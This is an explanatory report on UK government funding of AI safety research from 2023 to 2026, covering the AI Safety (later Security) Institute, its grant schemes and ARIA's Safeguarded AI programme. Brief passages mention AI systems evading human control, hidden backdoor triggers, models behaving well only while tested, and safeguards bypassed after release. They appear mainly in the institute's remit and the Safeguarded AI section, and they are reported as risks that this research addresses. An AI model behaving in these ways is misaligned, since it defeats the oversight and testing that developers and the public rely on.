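# UK government funding of AI safety research, 2023–2025

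## How did a £100 million taskforce become a permanent institute, and what did the money buy?

AI safety research studies the harm that AI systems can cause, whether by accident or through deliberate misuse, and how to prevent it. In 2023 the UK government set up what it called the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI. Over the next two years, public money reached the field in three ways: the government gave £100 million to a taskforce that it then turned into a permanent institute, it awarded grants to researchers outside government, and a public agency for high-risk research committed £59 million to its own programme.

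Most of this money comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for research. DSIT funds UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which supports universities, institutes and businesses in every field. National Technology's *UKRI commits £1.6bn in first AI strategy* describes UKRI as the country's largest public research funder. DSIT also funds the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research and gives its programme directors wide discretion over what to fund. The safety institute is part of DSIT and receives a small share of the money. For the 2025/26 financial year (April 2025 to March 2026), DSIT (2025) planned £8.8 billion for UKRI, £184 million for ARIA and £66 million for the institute.

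What such sums can achieve depends on whether they pay for evaluations or alignment research. An evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI system can do and how it behaves. Testers might ask a model to help with each stage of a cyber-attack, for instance, and record how far it gets and whether its safeguards hold. Alignment research looks for ways to design and train AI systems so that they act as their developers and users intend. Evaluations measure risk and can show alignment researchers where a method has failed, but they don't themselves make a system behave better. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that founded the institute, says that evaluations alone are "not sufficient to ensure safe and beneficial development" and may have fundamental limits even as a way of assessing risk.

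### The Taskforce

The £100 million was originally meant mainly for building and adopting AI, rather than for safety. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023 to build "sovereign" national capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and to spread their use across the economy. According to the government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the Taskforce would invest the money in infrastructure for these models and in public service procurement, and the first pilots in public services would start within six months. The press release cited research suggesting that broad adoption could triple national productivity growth. It presented safety mostly as a condition of adoption. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, argued that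 businesses and the public would use the systems with confidence only if they were safe and reliable.

Eight weeks later, the emphasis had moved towards safety. On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of the annual *State of AI* report, to chair the Taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research as a key focus for the months before the international AI safety summit the UK would host that autumn. Hogarth said the field had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated". To limit conflicts of interest, he agreed to measures including giving up personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

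Both announcements took as their model the Vaccine Taskforce, the small unit that had secured Covid-19 vaccines for the UK in 2020. The government wanted to copy its "agility and delegated authority", so the chair could decide quickly and would report directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. The Vaccine Taskforce could place orders with manufacturers, but no company had safe AI to sell, so Hogarth needed people who could test models and companies that would let them. By June, the companies had promised "early or priority access" to models for research and safety purposes.

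A committee chair later pressed Viscount Camrose, then a minister at DSIT, on whether the government had moved towards safety after its March 2023 White Paper on AI regulation. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Camrose acknowledged a shift and conceded that the White Paper's tone had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, but he insisted that its content had not.

In September 2023 the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to the House of Lords, Camrose (2023) gave the renamed body's funding as the original £100 million.

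On 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit at Bletchley Park, the government split up the Taskforce. Its research team became the core of the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and Hogarth remained chair. The Taskforce's other two missions, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the UK's own AI capabilities, had dominated the April announcement. They stayed in DSIT as policy functions.

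DSIT gave AISI three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, carrying out and encouraging basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. It gave AISI no regulatory power. The institute would not certify any system as safe, and it would not be responsible for a company's decision to release one.

### A permanent body with a movable remit

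DSIT described AISI as a permanent institution, "established for the long-term", but its legal position was much less secure because it was a unit of a ministry. A ministerial letter of January 2025, the *FST letter on AI governance*, records a commitment by the Labour government that took office in July 2024 to make AISI a statutory body, with a basis in an Act of Parliament. Almost two years later, AISI was still part of DSIT. Its website described it as a research organisation within the department on the page that carries the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, published by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, on 30 November 2026.

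Ministers can change the remit of such a unit by announcement, as they did in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would go on studying how AI could help people to develop chemical and biological weapons, mount cyber-attacks or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on subjects including the use of AI to make images of child abuse.

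In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that the institute's new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. In public, he also said the change would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy". A ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament added the geopolitical reason that, although American companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously, the UK needed to examine models from every country, both closed and open.

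Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security from the start. That is hard to accept in full, because the institute, which had rare access to unreleased models, gave up work on bias, a problem its founders had thought worth testing for. In 2023 DSIT had listed four priorities for evaluation: capabilities that help malicious users, the security of the systems themselves, loss of human control, and societal impacts, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* likewise said the institute would explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the extreme case of losing control of AI completely. DSIT had also described biased advice from chatbots as a harm that was already happening, while loss of control was a possibility that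 worried some experts.

The government had a better argument than continuity. DSIT had pointed out in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations that touch on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Universities and charities can study bias, and DSIT's paper listed several British organisations that already did. If AISI could not do everything, its work on weapons and cyber-attacks was the natural part to keep.

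The new name narrowed the work less than it might suggest. The AI Security Institute's undated description of its research, current in mid-2026, covers more than security in the ordinary sense. It includes alignment, the control of systems that are "somewhat misaligned", the ability of AI to copy itself or evade human control, its influence on people's views, and the resilience of society as AI spreads.

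### What the government promised and what it allocated

None of the government's main 2023 announcements divides the £100 million between safety research and the missions that stayed in DSIT. In its November policy paper, the government counted the whole sum as AI safety funding when it claimed that the UK was outspending every other country. The April announcement does not support this, because it earmarked the money for infrastructure and procurement. The £100 million is therefore best taken as an upper limit on what that first commitment could have put into safety. The announcements cover commitments, so DSIT's actual spending in 2023/24 and 2024/25 has to be taken from its annual accounts for those years.

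In the same paper, DSIT said that AISI would receive as much each year until 2030 as the Taskforce was due to get in 2024/25, provided it could demonstrate a continued need for that level of public money. The paper did not give the 2024/25 figure, so readers could not tell how much a year the government had promised. The condition also left any later government free to pay less if it judged that the need had shrunk.

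The first full run of figures came on 30 October 2025, when DSIT published its research plans to the end of the decade. These are allocations, in millions of pounds:

| Body | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 66 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| ARIA | 184 | 220 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| UKRI | 8,811 | 9,220 | 9,589 | 9,791 | 9,986 |

DSIT's figures for AISI total £240 million over the four years from 2026/27. Out-Law News reported that the then Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had pledged this sum in the 2025 Spending Review. DSIT warns that its actual spending may differ because it plans to move money between years and programmes.

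The plan matches the 2023 promise on duration, as it gives AISI an annual sum until 2029/30. But the promise was to repeat one fixed sum, and the plan provides £66 million in one year and £60 million in the next. Those amounts keep the promise only if the fixed sum was £60 million or less. If the Taskforce's funding for 2024/25 was higher, the plan fell short, and the government could defend it only by saying that AISI's need had diminished. DSIT did not say so, and explained in a note that the figures reflect "planned activity to maintain current operations".

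If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26. DSIT's total research budget, by contrast, was due to grow in real terms. Of the nine organisations and programmes in its table, only AISI and the UK's contribution to European Union programmes were due to receive less cash in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. So in the autumn of 2025 the government was planning to keep AISI's funding roughly flat during years in which it expected AI to advance quickly.

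That plan lasted a year, until HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October 2026 ahead of the Budget, promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing new AI systems, research and developing technical standards. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the whole package at around £600 million, including £165 million for a new biosecurity initiative, more than AISI received. On Budget day, 28 October, the Chancellor, John Healey, also announced a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit. According to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), the unit will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. This is closely related to AISI's work on loss of control, but the unit is funded separately.

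The Treasury did not specify which years the £120 million covers, although its announcement gave a yearly rate for another item, £10 million a year for work on AI and jobs. Spending the £120 million evenly over the three years from 2027/28 to 2029/30 would add £40 million a year and take AISI's annual budget to £100 million. A single-year increase would triple the budget for that year only, which would be poorly suited to paying permanent staff. If all of the money falls between 2026/27 and 2029/30, it raises the £240 million planned for that period by half.

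### Staff, computers and tests

A government answer to a parliamentary question, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, put the number of AI researchers in the Taskforce at 14. Its use of the name Frontier AI Taskforce dates it to between September and early November 2023. On 30 October 2023, Hogarth (2023) announced in his second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, that the research team had tripled in capacity and that its members had a combined 150 years of experience with frontier AI. He also reported 11 partner organisations, which worked on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. By July 2026, DSIT (2026) was reporting over 100 technical staff in its annual report for the year to March. That is about seven times the 14 researchers of 2023, though "technical staff" may be a wider category, and the 2026 figure excludes policy, operations and strategy staff.

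The money for supercomputers came from other budgets. Training and testing large models takes more computing power than most public bodies can afford, and by April 2023 the government had already set aside around £900 million for a general-purpose supercomputer and the AI Research Resource, a network of machines for AI researchers. The £100 million came on top of that. At its launch, AISI received priority access to the network, which was then valued at £300 million and was to include Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The AI Security Institute now says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing. Priority access means a place near the front of the queue, so the figure reflects the value of the machines rather than how much AISI uses them, and adding it to AISI's budget would overstate spending on safety.

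AISI uses its staff and machines mostly to test models. DSIT reports that AISI has examined more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers, including access to some systems before their public release. This testing is valuable because it gives the state its own measurements. In 2023, DSIT observed, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and no government or other outsider could verify the results. AISI has also published Inspect, a free software tool for running evaluations that other researchers can use and build on, and it has more than £15 million for grants.

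DSIT's founding paper mentions the risk that tests of this kind can underestimate a system because evaluators fail to draw out everything it can do. A model that does badly may be incapable of the task, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. More people and computing time reduce this uncertainty but don't eliminate it.

The other limit is AISI's lack of legal power, which more money, including the extra £120 million, does not fix. In a Commons debate of May 2026, published by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that AISI's analysis of models before release "did not prevent Grok's production of over 3 million sexualised images". Her complaint fairly describes the limits of testing, but it is less fair as a criticism of AISI, because DSIT had set it up without any power to delay or forbid a release. Even if a test had found the fault, the decision would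 have remained with Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. The minister in the debate had just pointed to the law that applies once a system is in use, including new powers to bring unregulated chatbots under the rules on illegal content. Dodds went on to raise mandatory vetting before release, which would require legislation.

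## How did the government choose and pay outside researchers?

AISI does most of its testing with its own staff, but between May 2024 and July 2025 the government announced three schemes to pay researchers elsewhere. The Systemic AI Safety Grants were for studying how society can withstand the effects of AI, and the Challenge Fund was for security research. The Alignment Project, by far the largest, was for making AI systems act as intended. Their advertised totals at launch came to £28.5 million. The amount of UK public money that reached researchers is harder to establish, because companies and other governments paid for part of the Alignment Project, and AISI left more than half of the money for the Systemic AI Safety Grants to later phases.

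### Systemic AI Safety Grants

Michelle Donelan announced these grants at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024. *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), the AI Safety Institute's guide for applicants, distinguishes systemic safety, which aims to protect society and its key infrastructure from the risks of AI in use, from model safety, which aims to make the models themselves safer. The Alan Turing Institute, for example, won a grant to study how AI-enabled disinformation during a security incident could lead to public disorder. A model-safety project might train a chatbot to refuse to write false reports, whereas researchers on a systemic project assume that false reports will circulate anyway and look for ways to limit the damage.

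The UK government announced up to £8.5 million for the scheme in *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*. The new Labour government opened the scheme in October 2024 with £4 million for a first phase, enough for about 20 projects of up to £200,000 each. Universities, businesses and charities could apply, but the lead researcher had to work for an organisation in the UK, and no more than 30 per cent of a grant could go to partners abroad.

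The AI Security Institute (AISI) had never run a grant scheme, so it relied on two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK (which supports businesses), to organise the reviewing. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel then assessed these, and AISI itself picked 20, fewer than 7 per cent of those submitted.

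Twenty grants of up to £200,000 each would total at most £4 million, so at least £4.5 million of the announced sum depended on a second phase. AISI had told applicants that the first phase would help it find promising directions for larger grants. By mid-2025, its grants page listed applications as closed, with no date for another round.

These awards are so broad that it is hard to separate safety research from what UKRI calls "responsible AI". In 2023 UKRI put £31 million into Responsible AI UK, a consortium led by the University of Southampton that studies how people can develop and use AI ethically and in ways the public will trust. If safety research is the study of harm from accidents and deliberate misuse, much of this spending falls outside it, because work on ethics, law, skills and public consultation is largely about how people should use AI that works as intended. But a recruitment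 system that marks down women has arguably malfunctioned, so researchers who study such bias can fairly say that they work on safety too. AISI also paid for AI risk training for union workers, a study of AI in local government decisions and research on privacy in wearable devices, any of which could have been part of a responsible AI programme. The definition used affects any total for safety funding, since Responsible AI UK alone received more than the Alignment Project has raised from all its funders.

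### The Challenge Fund

On 5 March 2025, the government launched a £5 million fund for research on the misuse of AI, the protection of critical systems and human oversight of AI that acts autonomously. The fund, announced in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, gave priority to work that would not happen without the grant. This time, researchers at academic institutions and non-profit organisations in any country could lead a project. Grants ran from £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund could support 25 to 100 projects.

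The government promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks. Contracts Finder (2025), the official website for public contracts, was still advertising the fund in July, with a closing date of 1 August. The promise and the closing date are compatible if the 12 weeks ran from each application, which fits the timetable in the AI Security Institute's *Grants*: up to four weeks for a first decision, about two for revising the proposal and four for the final decision. Neither page identifies any winners, so the £5 million is best treated as money offered rather than awarded.

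### The Alignment Project

AISI launched a larger scheme, the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025. It funds research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and on how to design systems that don't attempt them. AISI encouraged unsuccessful applicants to its earlier schemes to apply.

According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project offered three kinds of support. Grants of up to £1 million would pay for salaries and other research costs. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, would provide up to £5 million in credits for running experiments on its machines. Private investors would offer venture capital to companies developing commercial alignment products, in return for a share of each company.

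The AI alignment project launched with over £15 million, a large sum for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such work and Transformer's main funder, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. In February 2026, new partners brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase. The other new partners included Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and several philanthropic and investment funds.

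Only part of the £27 million is UK government spending. Three of the backers, AISI, UKRI and ARIA, spend UK public money, but neither of the government's two main announcements gives their combined share. Subtracting OpenAI's contribution and the C$1 million (roughly half a million pounds) pledged by the Government of Canada (2025) leaves at most about £21 million. If the total also counts the AWS credits at their full value, the maximum drops to about £16 million. The contributions of Microsoft, Anthropic, the charities and the Australian government would lower it further.

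The money is in more than one fund. The Canadian contribution went through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) and supported four projects, all in Canada (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Each project received C$165,000 (about £90,000) for one year, with a possible extension for a second.

### The first round

Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest, explaining the problem and how they would solve it in no more than 500 words. AISI judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to produce something usable, and whether the team could deliver it. Those who passed worked for several weeks with a "research sponsor" from AISI, who helped them improve their plan and budget. A panel that excluded the sponsors then reviewed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions.

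The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries. About one in 13 applications succeeded, a rate close to that of the Systemic AI Safety Grants. The first stage rejected seven in eight applications, while almost 60 per cent of those shortlisted won funding. AISI's timetable allowed only about a week between the application deadline and the first-stage results, a short time to compare hundreds of proposals from fields as different as economics and learning theory. The 41 shortlisted proposals that AISI did not fund are better evidence of unmet demand than the 700 or so it rejected earlier, because it had already judged the shortlisted ones worth developing.

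If the first round used the whole £27 million fund, its 60 projects received an average of £450,000 each, or about £370,000 in cash if £5 million of the total was computing credits. In February 2026 the government described the £27 million as "available", but an August version of the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* gives it as the amount awarded in the first round.

One of the best-known recipients is LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its system, Scientist AI, is being developed with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange, but if important reasoning happens inside a component, people could read every message and still miss it. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive.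 The project also tracks where information on the web comes from, to help the model distinguish fact from opinion.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford University are studying the training process. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, but many settings of those numbers can perform equally well on the training data, and some may behave badly elsewhere. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the numbers, influences which setting the model ends up with, but with current optimisers the result is hard to predict. Silverstein and a colleague developed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The grant pays for larger-scale tests, including tests of whether researchers can use this predictability to steer training towards aligned solutions when simpler, misaligned ones are also possible.

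Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, one of the four researchers in the Canadian group, is working on failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a model does something dangerous once in a million requests, a test of 10,000 requests has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million requests in a row without a failure. Jiang proposes using statistical methods designed for rare events, which evaluators of language models seldom use. Of the three projects, this one is the most directly relevant to AISI's own evaluations, because a widely used model can receive millions of requests a day.

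In their accounts of these projects, AISI and CIFAR describe aims rather than findings. AISI recommended projects of 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months where it paid for them directly. The shorter ones should therefore have finished by the end of 2026, while others still had a year or more to run.

The second round has not opened as planned. Ministers said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026) that it would open that summer. By August AISI had closed applications and thought it "unlikely" that it would run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. If the first round did use all £27 million, a second would have needed new money, which the government had not announced when it promised the summer opening.

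### Company money and independence

Four of the Alignment Project's backers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS, sell AI systems or the computing power that runs them, so they are helping to pay for research into the risks of their own products. They might favour projects that suit their plans or discourage the publication of embarrassing results. There is still a reasonable case for taking their money, because they profit from the technology that creates the risk, and at the average grant size OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Tom Quinn instead called £27 million "a rounding error" beside the industry's spending and questioned how seriously the companies took the effort.

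OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that its grant does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of vetted projects that can receive money. The timing supports this, because OpenAI announced the grant four months after the deadline for full applications. The same assurance is harder to extend to Anthropic and AWS, which were partners from the start. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria. This left room for influence, but it does not show that either company scored applications this way or that a low score from one funder would have been enough to reject a proposal.

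The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) main safeguards concern the people who judge applications. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI undertook to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage and kept research sponsors off the final panel, so that nobody would judge a proposal they had helped to write. These measures protect applicants more from favouritism by AISI staff than from pressure by a funder. The expert advisers also have outside ties. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, and Bengio advises the project that funded LawZero. The advisers guide the research agenda and the selection board makes the awards, which reduces the risk of conflicts without removing it, since the agenda affects who can win.

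A dispute in September 2026 showed how closely the public funders and the companies had become connected. Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair. Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by having the person step back from particular decisions. Her letter concerned ARIA's own investments, not the Alignment Project's awards, but ARIA and Anthropic both back the project.

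Publication has the weakest protection. The Systemic AI Safety Grants required researchers to make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public and to release any software under an open-source licence. For the Alignment Project, AISI said it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the funder, and advised researchers to check with the funder before releasing results. The project receives a free worldwide licence to use its researchers' work, but that licence does not require anyone to publish it. A guaranteed right to publish, with narrow exceptions for dangerous information, would have protected the research better than an assurance about how AISI chose it.

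## What did ARIA's £59 million programme try to prove, and why did it change course?

Statistical tests such as those Bei Jiang is developing can show that a dangerous failure is rare, but not that it is impossible. In 2024 ARIA began a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to find out whether mathematics could provide stronger assurance. Its first director, the software engineer David "davidad" Dalrymple, wanted to use formal verification, which means producing a mathematical proof, checkable by a computer, that a system meets a written specification. Engineers already verify a few critical pieces of software this way, and Dalrymple hoped to do the same for powerful AI systems that act in the physical world.

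The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), starts from the point that evaluations, including those AISI runs, can reveal dangerous behaviour but can't rule it out, because they cover only the prompts evaluators tried. Users will try other prompts, and they also build models into programs that call them repeatedly, which creates many more untested conditions. Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, makes the search more inventive but still can't cover every condition.

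*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which was tested in detail for months but had its safeguards bypassed by users within a day of its release. More testing may never reveal some faults. A saboteur could plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect, and a system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well until it is released.

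Tests are still informative. The same paper accepts that a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once in a million miles, as long as the roads and other drivers stay the same. But Dalrymple wanted a statement that would cover every starting condition in a defined range, including those no tester had thought of.

### How the gatekeeper would work

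The plan was to put a "gatekeeper" between an AI agent and the world. It would let the agent act only where a checked proof showed that the risk stayed below an agreed limit. One of Dalrymple's proposed uses was balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid. The limit there might be, for example, a one-in-a-million chance each day of a blackout affecting 100,000 homes.

Engineers begin with a model of the relevant part of the world: power stations, lines, batteries, demand and weather, with equations for how each affects the others. AI assistants would draft much of it, and human experts would audit it. The model has to handle two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers can use years of records to estimate the probability that the wind will drop sharply within an hour. Nobody has a reliable probability for a new kind of cyber-attack, so the model sets out what an attacker could do, and the proof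 must hold for all of those actions.

The operator then writes the safety specification in the model's language, requiring that from any normal operating condition, the probability of such a blackout within 24 hours is no more than 0.000001. If that holds every day, the chance of at least one such blackout in ten years is at most about 0.4 per cent. Dalrymple's own example of a specification was subtler. It counted only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing, so a blackout that a storm would have caused anyway would not count against the controller.

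Next, developers would train the controller, a neural network that decides which power stations and batteries to use. They would adapt it from a frontier model into a form that makes proofs easier, and give it a backup that performs less well but stays safe in a wider range of conditions.

A separate AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification. One method on Dalrymple's list uses a supermartingale, which here gives every state of the grid a risk score of zero or more. The score must be at least 1 in any blackout, and its expected value must never rise from one moment to the next under the controller. The probability of ever reaching a blackout then cannot exceed the starting score, because otherwise the expected score would have risen along the way. If every normal state scores 0.000001 or less, the controller meets the limit. The proof certificate consists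 of the scoring rule and the evidence that it meets these conditions.

Finally, an independent program checks the certificate. Finding a suitable scoring rule may take enormous effort, but a short program can mechanically confirm that it works, and people can verify that program, so nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof. Once the controller is running, a monitor compares measurements from the grid with the model and switches to the backup if they diverge.

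### Why rivals might agree to use it

A gatekeeper on one developer's systems doesn't constrain a rival that works without one. Dalrymple therefore modelled a race between two developers, each choosing between the safe route and unconstrained development. If taking the safe route means losing the race, both may choose unconstrained development, even though both would be better off if neither did. He calculated that the safe route becomes rational if it ends the period of acute danger in less than about 15 years and meanwhile yields more than about 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's value. Even then, it is rational only for a developer that expects its rival to take it too.

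The 5 per cent looks surprisingly low, but in the model the sacrifice is temporary. Developers earn a reduced share, *a*, for *T* years and the full value afterwards. Dalrymple discounted the future at 5.33 per cent a year, the US central bank's interest rate at the time. With *d* = 1/1.0533, the share of the total value that they keep is

*a*(1 − *d*^*T*) + *d*^*T*.

That comes to about 49 per cent at 5 per cent for 15 years, and 66 per cent at the 17 per cent and ten years that Dalrymple thought a successful programme could make possible. Giving up a half or a third of the benefit can be worthwhile if it removes a large risk of losing all of it.

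The case for cooperating depends on how large that risk is. Dalrymple assumed an even chance of an accident, which he defended as the least confident assumption. His sensitivity analysis shows that if an accident is unlikely enough, each developer again does better by racing. Two companies that disagree about the danger would therefore disagree about whether to cooperate. The real race also has more than two developers.

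### A proof is only as good as its model

Even a flawless proof covers only the engineers' model of the grid. If they overlooked the fact that thousands of home batteries run the same software, one faulty update could switch them all off and cause a blackout, even though every step of the proof was valid and the checker had accepted the certificate.

Dalrymple and Skalse's paper first replies to this objection that engineers can account for the model's own chance of being wrong. If that chance is at most ε in each of *n* steps, a controller with a valid proof meets its specification in reality with probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For a grid modelled in hourly steps, with a one-in-a-million chance of error in each, the model could fail on 24 days in a million, when the operator will accept a blackout on only one. As with Jiang's rare failures, confirming even that error rate would take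 about three million observations without a mismatch, or more than 340 years at one an hour. Engineers could pool data from many grids or rely on well-tested physics, but even with a proof they would still need evidence, about the model rather than the AI.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argued that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so if AI is dangerous enough to need a gatekeeper, good enough models of the world must be possible. This reply is weaker because a safety model has to cover everything that might go wrong, while an attacker needs only one plan that works. People also cannot easily audit what a neural network knows.

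Their best answer is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a written model lets engineers and regulators challenge them. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that they are accurate enough. The thesis addressed this problem partly by seeking uses where scientists already understand the system and small measurement errors don't grow out of control. Power grids fit that description much better than chatbots, because whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the person who receives it.

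### Where the money was meant to go

ARIA split the programme into technical areas, which are easier to follow by name because it renumbered them in 2026. Theory came first, with a budget of £3.5 million. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, most of them at universities, which together were to define the languages in which people and AI systems would write models, specifications and proofs. The budget averages about £160,000 per project, but the list does not give individual sums. Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, describes the funding for a call that closed in May 2024, while the theory competition was under way, as an estimate. At least seven of the projects had closed by September 2026, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

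ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) call for infrastructure and interfaces offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams to write the software that stores models and checks proofs, and to make it usable for experts who are not mathematicians. ARIA could end a project after 12 months if it saw no viable way forward. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* reports that another £3.4 million was for work on law, governance and public decision-making. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on this area lists six teams, including one studying how to combine different people's views about acceptable risk.

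ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) call for application teams offered £5.4 million for about ten pilots, and ARIA funded nine. These teams were to find out what users needed and draft the first models by hand. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. Two to four teams would then have shared a second round of funding to develop working products. The call gives the budget for that round as £8.4 million in one place and £8.2 million in another.

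The largest award, £18 million, was for a single organisation to develop machine learning systems that would draft models, find proofs and train controllers. In its *Safeguarded AI* (2025) call, ARIA first offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to write full proposals, and warned that it might not choose a winner. The winner had to be a UK-based non-profit with at least £3.6 million promised from other sources. It also needed exceptional security, because a method for making AI obey any specification would also make it obey a malicious one.

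| Area | Original budget (£ million) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 3.5 | 22 projects |
| Infrastructure and interfaces | 14.2 | Went ahead, later expanded |
| Law, governance and public decisions | 3.4 | Six teams |
| Applications, pilots | 5.4 | Nine teams |
| Applications, products | 8.4 | Dropped in favour of cybersecurity |
| Machine learning, proposals | 1.0 | Up to five teams |
| Machine learning, main award | 18.0 | Cancelled |
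| Total | 53.9 | |

This leaves about £5 million of the £59 million unexplained. ARIA planned a second phase of the work on governance and must also have had running costs, but it gave no figure for either in its calls.

### Why ARIA cancelled the £18 million award

ARIA published its *Safeguarded AI* (2025) call for the main award on 25 June 2025 but stopped the selection without choosing a winner. Dalrymple explained why in an interview on 28 November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills he had planned to fund. He had already concluded that he would probably select no one. When he mentioned this, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

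Few public funders could have dropped their largest award so quickly. The decision kept ARIA from spending £18 million on work that companies might do anyway. The applicants lost out, as some had spent months preparing proposals with ARIA's funding.

A further reason appeared in May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis by Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before its launch and had by then succeeded Dalrymple as director. He stayed on as an adviser. Ammann wrote that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. This damaged the original plan more than the progress of frontier models did. With better models, ARIA could get some of the machine learning without paying for it, but Dalrymple's strategic argument depended on rivals agreeing to use the result.

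ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page gives a related reason for dropping the second round of applications. ARIA had hoped that developers might keep high-risk AI from open release, but now believed they would not. A gatekeeper cannot contain a dangerous model that anyone can download and run without it.

Ammann therefore changed the programme's aim to what she called societal resilience, which meant making software and infrastructure harder to attack, whoever or whatever is attacking. She wrote that the £18 million had moved to the tools, which would now let large numbers of AI agents write models and proofs in parallel. Cybersecurity became the first application, and by December 2026 ARIA was backing eight projects in it with £22 million. These ranged from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

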